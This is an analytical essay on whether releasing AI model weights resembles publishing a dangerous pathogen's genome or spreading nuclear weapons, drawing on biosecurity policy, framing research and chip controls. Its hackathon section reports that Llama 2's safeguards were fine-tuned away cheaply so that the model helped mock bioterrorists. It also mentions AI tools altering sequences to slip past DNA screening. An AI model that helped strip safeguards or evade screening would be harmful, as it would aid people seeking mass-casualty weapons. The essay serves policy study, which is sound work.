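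Khong considered the possibility that officials chose war for other reasons and mentioned Korea afterwards because it sounded good. He looked at memos and records of private meetings, where officials had no public to win over, and interviewed some of the people involved. He used this evidence for process tracing, which means following a decision step by step to see whether the supposed cause appears before the choice and plays a part in it.

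He also checked whether the analogy fitted the option that officials chose. In late 1964 they considered continuing as before, bombing the North hard and fast, or increasing the bombing gradually while offering to talk, and they chose the last. The Korean analogy explains this choice because it supported fighting but carried a warning against provoking China. The lesson of Munich was to resist aggressors, which either kind of bombing would have done, so it can't explain why officials chose the gradual one. Officials who only wanted an excuse for war would not have needed the warning about China.

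That argument makes it more likely than not that the comparison with Korea influenced officials, but it doesn't prove it. China bordered North Vietnam and supported it, so officials had reason to fear Chinese intervention even if they had never thought about Korea. Officials also lobby one another in private, so even in a secret memo they may use a comparison to win an argument.

Some of those memos were about the analogies themselves. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed escalation, listed how South Vietnam differed from Korea. South Korea had had a stable government, the United Nations had backed its defence, and the enemy had sent an army across a border instead of relying largely on an insurgency. Ball thought France's experience was a better guide. The following June Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, questioned in a memo whether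 the French analogy was useful, and stressed how different the American position was.

### The Gulf War debate in Congress

In a 1995 article, Andrew Taylor and John Rourke studied the analogies used in Congress in January 1991, when members debated whether to authorise war against Iraq. Supporters of war talked about Hitler and Munich, while opponents talked about Vietnam. Taylor and Rourke found that members seemed to choose analogies that suited their existing preferences, which followed party and ideology, rather than base their votes on the analogies.

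The votes fit this account. The House of Representatives authorised war by 250 to 183 and the Senate by 52 to 47. Only five Republicans in the two chambers voted against it, compared with about 70 per cent of Democrats. It is unlikely that nearly every Republican independently judged Munich the closer historical match.

Khong's findings and those of Taylor and Rourke could both be right, because they studied different people at different stages. Legislators usually give floor speeches to explain a position to voters and colleagues after they have settled on it. Johnson's advisers were still choosing among options, several of which would have satisfied the same political instincts. An analogy can have more influence on people who agree on a goal but are unsure how to reach it. In the debate over open models, that would describe officials who want to reduce the danger and must choose between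 testing, licensing and a ban, but not a company that sells closed models or one whose business depends on open ones.

Analogies may also influence decisions before anyone votes. In a review for LawAI, Maas argues that they can affect which technologies researchers study and which of the resulting risks reach the regulatory agenda. A study of speeches and votes would miss this influence, since the members of Congress in 1991 were debating a question that others had already framed.

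### Listing likenesses and differences

Neustadt and May wanted officials to separate what they knew from what was unclear. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they also tried to guard against careless analogies by advising anyone tempted by a comparison to write down how the past and present situations were alike and how they differed before deciding anything.

One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. After an outbreak at an American army base killed a soldier, officials thought of the influenza pandemic of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people worldwide. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after reports linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness. A list of differences would have included antibiotics, which doctors in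 1918 did not have for the pneumonia that often follows flu. As the months passed, officials could have added that the virus was not spreading beyond the base.

Neustadt and May's advice takes little effort to follow. The crime experiments suggest that people rarely notice when a comparison affects them, and writing the comparison down at least makes them aware of it. But the case for the advice rests on historical episodes, not on a trial comparing officials who made a list with officials who didn't. The memos of Ball and Bundy are a reason for caution, because both men pointed out differences but applied the method mainly to the analogy they disliked. It would probably work better if officials had to list the differences for their own favourite comparison, or if someone who disagreed with them did it.

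### Comparisons for AI

Researchers have tested a few comparisons for AI itself. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues ran an experiment within a nationally representative online survey. People who read a text presenting AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read one presenting it as "Pandora's box", the container in Greek myth whose evils nobody could put back. Pictures, including some of menacing AIs from films, had no effect by themselves but changed how people responded to the texts.

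The Pandora's box analogy resembles the argument that nobody can recall published weights. But the survey asked about developing, funding and banning AI in general, and someone could want more AI research while opposing the release of dangerous models. The difference between the two groups also doesn't show whether the hopeful text raised support or the frightening one lowered it.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on wording, has turned similar research into instructions. Its *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tells advocates to say that AI "echoes" injustice in society, or that it acts like an amplifier and "turns up the volume" on bias. The supporting methods supplement, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), describes three surveys of 7,867 American adults in total. The surveys ran between July 2022 and March 2023, so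 most of the answers came before or shortly after the launch of ChatGPT.

The effects were modest. A message that used the echo metaphor alone raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75 per cent compared with a control group, which was not statistically significant. A message that also said AI echoes the interests of powerful people raised it by 6.5 per cent. The amplifier metaphor moved two beliefs about bias by about 4 per cent each, and one of those results was only marginally significant. The control group read nothing, while the others read a paragraph explaining how AI works and how bias gets into it, so the metaphor may have contributed little beyond that explanation. The surveys also asked about support for regulation, but the results FrameWorks Institute presents in favour of the two metaphors concern beliefs about bias.

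An older survey, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested messages about the "AI arms race", an analogy that treats AI development as military competition. All participants first read that the United States and China were starting such a race. Some then read an article urging America to stay ahead, others a warning by Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and others an appeal by the physicist Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of humanity. Only the Musk article made much difference. Among those who read it, agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was 27 per cent lower. Because everyone had read about an arms race, the experiment compares arguments within the analogy and does not measure how the analogy itself affects opinion.

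In a much larger study, *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They recruited about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors, which they grouped into 20 common types, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. Over the period, people's metaphors became 34 per cent more human-like and 41 per cent warmer, by the researchers' measures.

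These metaphors, together with the warmth, competence and human likeness they implied, accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18 per cent in their willingness to use it. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. Cheng and colleagues did not assign the metaphors at random, so their data cannot show whether the metaphor or the distrust came first. People who already distrust AI have good reason to call it a thief, just as members of Congress who already opposed the Gulf War had good reason to mention Vietnam. *Metaphors for AI*, Making Science Public's survey of recent research, therefore goes too far in taking the link as evidence that someone could manipulate trust through metaphor.

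None of these studies covered whether developers should publish a model's weights. Making Science Public lists the language of AI safety and security among the subjects that scholars of metaphor have neglected. A useful experiment would give six groups the same description of a model and the same relevant facts, so that only the comparison varied. Five groups would each read one comparison, likening the model's release to sharing a pathogen's genome, nuclear weapons, guns, encryption or open-source software, and the sixth would read none. Researchers would ask for people's views before and after. If the effects were as small as in the 2015 crime experiment, the experiment would need nearly 500 people in each group, or about 2,900 altogether.

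## Is releasing weights like publishing a dangerous pathogen's genome?

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He wrote that anyone who finds the answer obvious should think twice about publishing the algorithms and weights of an AI that matches human experts at almost any mental task.

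Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, doesn't oppose sharing in general, and his question was about models stronger than the current ones. He conceded that open release might currently do more good than harm for safety, because it lets academics study models that are apparently too weak to cause a catastrophe. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he added that his own research group uses leading open models.

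Critics replied that scientists have already published such a sequence. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Researchers published its genome in the early 1990s, and anyone can download it from a database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). If publishing it was reasonable, Bengio's example supports the opposite of his conclusion. But publishing it may have been a mistake that has not yet caused harm.

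Since the smallpox virus's genome was published, governments have protected people by controlling the virus and its physical DNA, not by keeping the sequence secret. The virus no longer exists in nature, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold it. The World Health Organization forbids any other laboratory to possess more than a fifth of the genome as physical DNA. Since 2004, American law has set a minimum of 25 years in prison for anyone who makes the virus without permission.

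The disagreement is therefore about whether safety depends on secret information or on scarce materials and skill. If secrecy is the only barrier, publication removes it. Publication does much less harm when materials and skill are the main barrier, but only while they stay scarce.

### A germ, a blueprint and a tutor

People who compare AI models with pathogens can mean three different things. Some picture the model as a germ that escapes from a laboratory and can't be recalled. Released weights can't be recalled either, but they spread differently. A virus copies itself inside people who don't want it, and an outbreak grows when each patient infects more than one other person on average, whereas a file of weights stays where it is until somebody chooses to copy it. Quarantine makes little sense when everyone who has the model chose to get it. The comparison would better suit an AI that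 copied itself onto other computers without permission, which a closed model might also do.

Bengio's question compares the weights to a blueprint. A genome and a set of weights are both long strings of symbols that anyone can copy for free, and the danger of each comes from what people do with it. But a genome is inert until someone with a laboratory builds the organism, whereas someone with enough hardware can run a downloaded model the same day.

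Others fear that a model will coach somebody through making a pathogen. This is a claim about cause and effect rather than an analogy, and researchers can test it by giving people a model and measuring what they achieve. Whether it is true doesn't depend on how closely weights resemble a genome.

All three ideas involve viruses, so they are easy to confuse. In the same paragraph as his question about the genome, Bengio argues that biological weapons favour the attacker, who can develop them in secret and release them at once while defenders struggle to find a cure. This is a reason to worry about what a powerful AI might do or help people do, but it doesn't support the claim that weights resemble a DNA sequence.

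### Genomes and weights compared

The seven features from earlier separate the blueprint comparison into parts that hold and parts that don't.

| Feature | Genome of a dangerous virus | Weights of a capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Nothing for the sequence; the first live virus takes laboratory work | Nothing |
| Possibility of recall | None for the sequence | None |
| Material chokepoint | Synthetic DNA, equipment and trained people | Hardware, which users can rent |
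| Cost of independent re-creation | Low with a sample of the virus, very high without one | Very high, though rivals may catch up within months |
| Breadth of use | Vaccines, tests and research | Almost any work done with words or code |
| Offence–defence balance | Depends on whether the virus is already spreading | Differs between fields |
| Marginal risk | Depends on who can already get the virus | Depends on which models and tools people already have |

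The critics also argue by analogy when they reply that publishing the smallpox genome did no visible harm, so publishing weights won't either. Under Bartha's test, they must state what made the publication harmless. The most likely answer is the difficulty of physically making the virus. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access…*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) describe smallpox as largely out of reach for anyone but a state because its genome is large and hard to assemble.

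Whether weights have a similar chokepoint depends on the harm. A model can help write and carry out a cyberattack using only computers, so the smallpox example offers almost no reassurance about hacking. Someone trying to start an epidemic still needs a laboratory, materials and practice. The reply therefore has some force against fears about biology, although people often use it to defend open release in general.

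Turning written information into a working biological weapon has been very difficult. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from the history of several weapons programmes that hands-on expertise and good organisation mattered more than access to written information. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed.

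But a model might help people overcome their lack of skill in a way that a genome cannot, because it can answer questions and suggest what went wrong. So even if lack of skill protects us from a published genome, it may not protect us from a model that teaches skills. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, submitted to the US government in March 2024, adds that the barriers are probably falling anyway, because machines can do more of the laboratory work and people can pay to use some of them remotely.

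The comparison to a pathogen's genome exaggerates the case for restricting model weights in one respect, because it understates how many people a restriction would affect. Withholding one virus's genome inconveniences a small number of specialists, far fewer than would have adapted a general-purpose model.

It can also be right to publish the genome of a dangerous virus. In January 2020 scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and vaccine developers started work from it within days. Because the virus was already spreading, publication greatly helped defenders without helping attackers. An attacker would gain much more from the genome of a virus that no longer circulates, such as smallpox. Releasing a model resembles the coronavirus case if attackers already have something equally capable, and the smallpox case if they don't. Since the answer to Bengio's question varies even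 among viruses, the question can show only that sharing knowledge isn't always good, not that sharing weights is bad.

### The 2023 hackathon

Gopal and colleagues tried to test directly whether a model could act as a tutor, using models that are now very old. They held a hackathon, a short group exercise, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 17 participants, who ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each posed as a bioterrorist and tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to it, and they estimated a 95 per cent chance that it would fail to spread today.

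Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, at the time the largest model with public weights. One was Meta's own version, with safeguards. Outside developers had fine-tuned the other, nicknamed "Spicy", to answer anything, and Gopal and colleagues had trained it further on virology papers. Participants could also search the web.

Their instructions were to state their murderous intentions openly, which no real terrorist would do, so that Llama 2 could stand in for a future model with excellent safeguards. Llama 2's safeguards were unreliable, but it would still refuse a request that mentioned killing millions. Eleven of the 17 followed the instruction closely.

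Meta's version almost always refused, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. The researchers checked the conversations against a private list of the information needed to obtain the virus. In one to three hours, no participant found everything needed for any route, although one came very close. The researchers then questioned the Spicy model themselves and found that it could supply what participants had missed. They also reported that it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, which requires much of the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

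No group attempted the task with the internet alone. As the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out, the study did not compare the model's help with ordinary internet access or formally measure how effective the help was. It therefore does not estimate marginal risk. A participant who learned something from the Spicy model might have learned it at least as quickly from a search engine, given how much time people lost to the model's invented references.

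Gopal and colleagues answer that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. People use AI models because the models are convenient, and convenience affects what people attempt. They were also concerned about future models, as their paper's title makes clear.

The paper makes a convincing case that safeguards on released models are easy to remove. Removing them from Llama 2 cost about $200, compared with several million dollars to train the model, and better refusals would not have helped if anyone with the weights could train them away. The paper's claim that later models would be capable enough to help a terrorist is much less convincing, because it rests on extrapolation. Extra training on virology papers, which cost about $20, made no noticeable difference to the Spicy model's ability. The study also lacked a comparison group, which researchers have since included in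 controlled trials.

In a paper about viruses, Gopal and colleagues recommended making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes that follow and requiring them to carry insurance. They took the idea from the rules for nuclear power plants rather than from the comparison with viruses.

### From the 1918 virus to horsepox

In 2005 researchers published the last parts of the 1918 flu virus's genome and rebuilt the virus from synthetic DNA. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new panel that advised the US government, reviewed the work shortly before publication and supported it. But in the *New York Times*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called publication "extremely foolish" and described the genome as the design of a weapon of mass destruction. There has been no known attack with the virus since. Widespread immunity may be the main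 reason, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen with a virus to which nobody was immune.

The board was more cautious in December 2011, when it asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions of two bird flu studies without the details that would let others repeat the work. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, a common substitute for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person.

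In March 2012 the board reversed itself after seeing revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

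An AI developer can let outsiders use a model without giving them the weights. The board had no similar option, because scientists can't use a method without knowing it. Restricting a model therefore gives up fewer of the benefits than redacting a paper does.

Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped this line of work voluntarily. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the halt lasted until January 2013, and the US government announced new rules the following month. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for gain-of-function research (work that gives a pathogen new abilities) that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. The pause first affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted about half of them. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The review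 committee saw only a handful of projects in its first few years.

These rules applied to research funded by the US government. In Canada, a team led by the virologist David Evans built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that poses little danger to people, from mail-order DNA. A drug company funded the work, which cost about $100,000. Two other journals rejected the paper, but *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after its committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

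When researchers published the smallpox genome in the early 1990s, nobody could build a virus of that size from its sequence. A quarter of a century later, a skilled team could build horsepox, a close relative. Publishing the genome may have been sensible at the time, but nobody could withdraw it when the technology changed. The weights of a weak model could likewise become dangerous after it is too late to withdraw them, if someone finds a better way to fine-tune the model or connects it to laboratory robots.

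### The rules in late 2026

The US government tried again in May 2024 with a policy that brought more experiments under review. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the earlier rules, gave it an A minus but objected that the public would learn little about the risky studies under review. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. By September, according to Reason (2025), the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy.

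The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for work that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, which include making a pathogen more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. So the government now refuses to fund the kind of experiment that its own scientists did on the 1918 virus. A single independent body reviews projects that might fall under the ban. Agencies and universities have deadlines that run into January 2027, and the 2025 suspension continues until the new system is in place.

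Most of these rules govern whether scientists may do an experiment. On publication, the policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review. It doesn't apply to privately funded research, though it encourages privately funded institutions to follow similar procedures. Extending the rules to them would take an act of Congress.

The US Government's strictest rules on pathogen research do not treat biological AI models as pathogens. They largely exempt purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. A laboratory can't use federal money to build a forbidden design, but the rules don't prohibit producing the design on a computer. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the administration chose to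 have a group of officials monitor AI in biology rather than bar funding for it.

A separate policy from November 2026 tightens control over the materials needed to make a pathogen. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy only from suppliers that do both. The policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, but it does not apply to private buyers.

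If safety depends on materials rather than secrets, the policy that follows is to screen DNA orders. Screening leaves genomes public, and it would hinder a terrorist whether the instructions came from a library or an open model. Ryan Greenblatt expects a high death toll from releasing sufficiently capable weights under present defences, but he accepts in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that much better screening could reduce the risk. But screening is also vulnerable to AI. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop at which James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience described a test in which AI tools altered protein sequences enough to get past some screening systems.

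### Did holding back delay anyone?

Restrictions delayed the scientists who obeyed them. The H5N1 papers came out about half a year later than they might have, the voluntary halt lasted a year, and the funding pause stopped some projects for three years. Nobody knows whether the restrictions also delayed an attacker, because nobody is known to have tried to use the results. Supporters of restriction therefore can't point to an attack it prevented, though opponents can show only that full publication has been safe so far.

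The timing of a restriction seems to matter more than its severity. By December 2011 the H5N1 experiments were finished, Fouchier had presented his at a conference, and many people knew roughly what the teams had done. The funding pause took effect before there were results to suppress, and it stopped at least some experiments in American laboratories. It didn't apply to other countries or private sponsors, as the horsepox work showed.

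AI developers can exert control earlier, during training, by leaving dangerous material out of the data so that the model never learns it. EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins, removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of its ESM3 model. According to the National Academies, the company's Nick Sofroniew admitted that this made the model less valuable to people who study viruses or develop vaccines.

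Leaving data out of an open model is also less final than cancelling an experiment, because outsiders can add some of it back. The developers of Evo, a model that can design DNA, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that less than a month after they published the weights, somebody had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. That project wasn't sinister, since it involved viruses commonly used in gene therapy.

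### Reviewing one case at a time

Biosecurity specialists use the term "information hazard" for knowledge that could cause harm if it spread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term, applied it to true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Gopal and colleagues, who withheld their full conversation logs because they considered them an information hazard, use a narrower definition that excludes information readily available elsewhere. The smallpox genome is already public, so it is an information hazard by Bostrom's definition but not by theirs. Two reviewers using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about a paper and still disagree about whether it is hazardous.

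Diggans saw something similar when Twist Bioscience and Microsoft sent the results of their screening test to outside reviewers. According to the National Academies, the reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk, and the most cautious had the most influence because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. No one could settle the dispute by experiment, since that would have meant making the suspect proteins to see whether they worked as weapons. Sofroniew's company, by contrast, asked reviewers to concentrate on concrete and immediate risks, and they agreed fairly easily.

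Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and block work that poses little danger. About half of 40 projects that the US government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, thinks the 2026 policy is so vaguely worded that officials could apply it too loosely or too harshly.

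Review would be harder still for weights. An expert can find a dangerous paragraph in a paper and ask the author to delete it, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Reviewers instead have to prompt the model and infer its abilities from the output, and they may miss an ability that appears only after fine-tuning. Developers also don't need approval from anyone equivalent to a journal editor. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the workshop that even in biology, many developers of AI tools bypass journals and post their models online.

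### Biosafety levels for AI

Laboratories match their precautions to the microbe, using four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, staff may work in sealed suits with their own air supply. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI safety levels, loosely modelled on this system. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, would need level 3 protections.

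Borrowing the levels has an advantage over asking whether models in general are like pathogens, because it ties the precautions to how dangerous a particular model is. A small translation model wouldn't need the precautions used for Ebola. The comparison with textbooks also makes marginal risk part of the definition.

However, biosafety levels were mainly a response to accidents. The US Government distinguishes biosafety, which reduces unintentional exposure and release, from biosecurity, which prevents theft and deliberate misuse. Anthropic's level 3 takes its name from biosafety but deals largely with theft and misuse, which are biosecurity concerns.

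The levels are also of little use once a model is public. Laboratory precautions work because the organism stays in the laboratory. Anthropic's level 3 requires strong protection against theft of the weights, which is pointless if anyone can download them. A developer could use such levels to decide when to stop publishing models, but they don't make it safe to publish a dangerous one.

Grading a model's danger is less certain than grading a microbe's. Microbiologists can draw on decades of infections to judge how easily an organism spreads, how ill it makes people and whether treatments work, whereas AI developers rely on tests of new systems. Anthropic first applied its level 3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A grade that is accurate at release may also become inaccurate if outsiders can fine-tune the weights.

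Biologists are also subject to outside oversight. Institutions with NIH funding for genetic engineering must register a biosafety committee. Under the current rules, which NIH (2026) summarises alongside proposed changes, they must immediately report even potential exposures in level 3 and level 4 laboratories, and the public can request the reports under freedom of information law. By contrast, Anthropic wrote its own safety levels and decides which one applies to each of its models. NIH can impose its duties as a condition of funding, but private companies pay for most leading AI models, so comparable duties for those companies would require legislation.

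## Is releasing weights like spreading nuclear weapons?

The rules on nuclear weapons bind nearly every government, whereas American rules on dangerous pathogens mostly bind scientists who take federal money. The nuclear rules also seem to have worked. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, points out in Asterisk that only nine countries have the atomic bomb, while jet engines, radar and electronic computers, which appeared in the same decade, have spread everywhere. Anyone who thinks some AI models are too dangerous to publish has reason to ask why the bomb spread so little and whether governments could achieve the same with AI.

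Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's AI models, gave the best-known version of the comparison. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that he told a Toronto conference in February 2024 that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024) reports a clearer explanation from that August. Training a large model can cost more than $100 million, which few criminals could afford, but Hinton feared they would fine-tune published weights for cyberattacks. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he calls releasing such weights "crazy" and worries that one person could design something like Covid.

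Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar comparison about chip exports in January 2026. The US government was moving to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, which Amodei likened to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). A chip sale differs from a release of weights because the buyer is known, the seller can refuse the next order, and each chip works in only one place at a time. So someone could agree with Amodei about chips and still want developers to publish their weights.

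### The case for treating AI like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most detailed argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their plan covers deterrence, economic competition and non-proliferation, but only the part on non-proliferation is relevant to open release.

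Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to become capable of helping terrorists build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Governments keep other weapons of mass destruction from terrorists by controlling the ingredient that is hardest to get. For nuclear weapons, that ingredient is fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. They argue that for AI it is computing power, and they want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests.

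Rival powers also share an interest in keeping dangerous technology from terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped contain Russia's poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country would gain if they fell into unknown hands. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might guard its AI chips for the same reason. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI safety in September 2026, according to Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

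Hendrycks and colleagues consider weights that could help make a weapon of mass destruction "irreversibly proliferated" once a developer publishes them. They think this may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a bioweapon. They propose an international agreement not to release any model that matches an expert virologist, and they base it on the treaty against biological weapons. They use the nuclear comparison to support their plans for chips, but they don't derive a rule for open weights from it.

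Extreme harm and a shared interest among governments are good reasons to want to stop some models from spreading, but they don't show that governments can do it.

### Objections to the comparison

Nuclear technology has one use that matters far more to governments than the rest, while AI has uses in almost every field. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make this their first objection to using nuclear rules as a model for AI in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). This breadth means that restriction would sacrifice more benefits, as in the comparison with a virus's genome, but it doesn't show that restriction would fail or that a model useful to hospitals is harmless when others use it.

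Nuclear inspectors can also look for specific activities that suggest work on a weapon. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so other governments take notice if it does either. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, point out that an AI model's peaceful and harmful uses can't be separated this way, because a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

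They separate peaceful from military nuclear work too sharply, however, when they write that enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. As Robichaud explains, the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants, and a country can come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaking the rules. Models are harder to divide into peaceful and military than reactors are, but there has been some ambiguity in applying nuclear rules too.

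Governments built the first atomic bombs, whereas private companies build most AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models produced by companies in 2023 and two produced by governments. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, from March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this difference to attack the nuclear comparison in a different dispute, over whether the Pentagon should be able to dictate terms to Anthropic. Some people had defended the Pentagon by imagining a private company that owned the atomic bomb. Patel replied that a bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialisation, and that several companies can build AI. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, and governments banned or regulated those weapons without taking control of every factory. He wants them to ban destructive uses of AI in the same way.

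Nuclear weapons fit badly with the pattern of governing a technology by banning its harmful uses, because governments control uranium and plutonium long before anyone uses a weapon. Such bans work best when people fear punishment and society can recover from their crimes. Opponents of open release are mostly thinking of attackers who don't fear punishment and whose crimes would be very hard to recover from.

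Horowitz and Kahn also observe that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude bomb changes how other countries treat it, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This seems right for competition between armies, where last year's model may be worth little against this year's. It is less reassuring about terrorists, because an outdated model stays dangerous if it is capable enough to guide a novice through making a pathogen.

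### Chips, fissile material and weights

Horowitz and Kahn's most important objection is that AI has no ingredient that governments can keep from others, as they can with plutonium and enriched uranium. They acknowledge that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But they expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually and cite reports of large-scale smuggling. Better algorithms can also make up for missing chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its open-weight model R1 despite severe restrictions on buying hardware. DeepSeek said R1 rivalled the leading closed models.

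The objection goes a little too far. Horowitz and Kahn describe fissile materials as minerals that few places have, but uranium ore is fairly common and plutonium hardly occurs in nature. The plants that enrich uranium are scarce, as are the reactors and chemical works that produce plutonium. Factories for advanced chips are scarce in much the same way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens AI training to uranium enrichment because each needs an input that is hard to produce and happens in a facility that outsiders can detect.

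*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) also compares chips with uranium, and it favours controlling chips. It concedes that chips are harder to detect at a border because they give off no radiation. It describes as a much more serious limit the lack of an obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights.

Unlike enriched uranium, a model's weights can be copied. If training a model is like enriching uranium, the weights are the enriched uranium, the product of all the expensive equipment. But someone who gives away half their uranium has only half left, and anyone who wants more has to enrich it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone can have a complete copy without having to train the model. In this respect the weights are more like a bomb design, which is also information. However, a bomb design is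 useless to someone without fissile material, whereas someone with a model's weights needs only computing hardware to use them.

| | Bomb design | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more | Almost nothing | Very high | High | Almost nothing |
| Can inspectors find it? | No | Often, by its radiation | Sometimes, in large data centres | No |
| Can a government seize it? | Not every copy | Yes | Yes | Not every copy |
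| What the holder still needs | Fissile material and engineering | A design and engineering | A model, or the data and skill to train one | Hardware, which users can rent |

A smuggling case shows how release weakens controls on chips. In 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that, according to Gomes, had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. The largest training clusters have more than 100,000, so the buyers would have struggled to train a leading model. But one copy of DeepSeek R1 runs on eight to sixteen such chips, so they could have run about 330 to 660 copies at once.

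Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should impose controls before dangerous weights become widely available. Release would let one person with moderate skill bypass the huge amount of computing that training requires. They also expect chip controls to delay the spread of a capability more than prevent it, because training gets cheaper every year.

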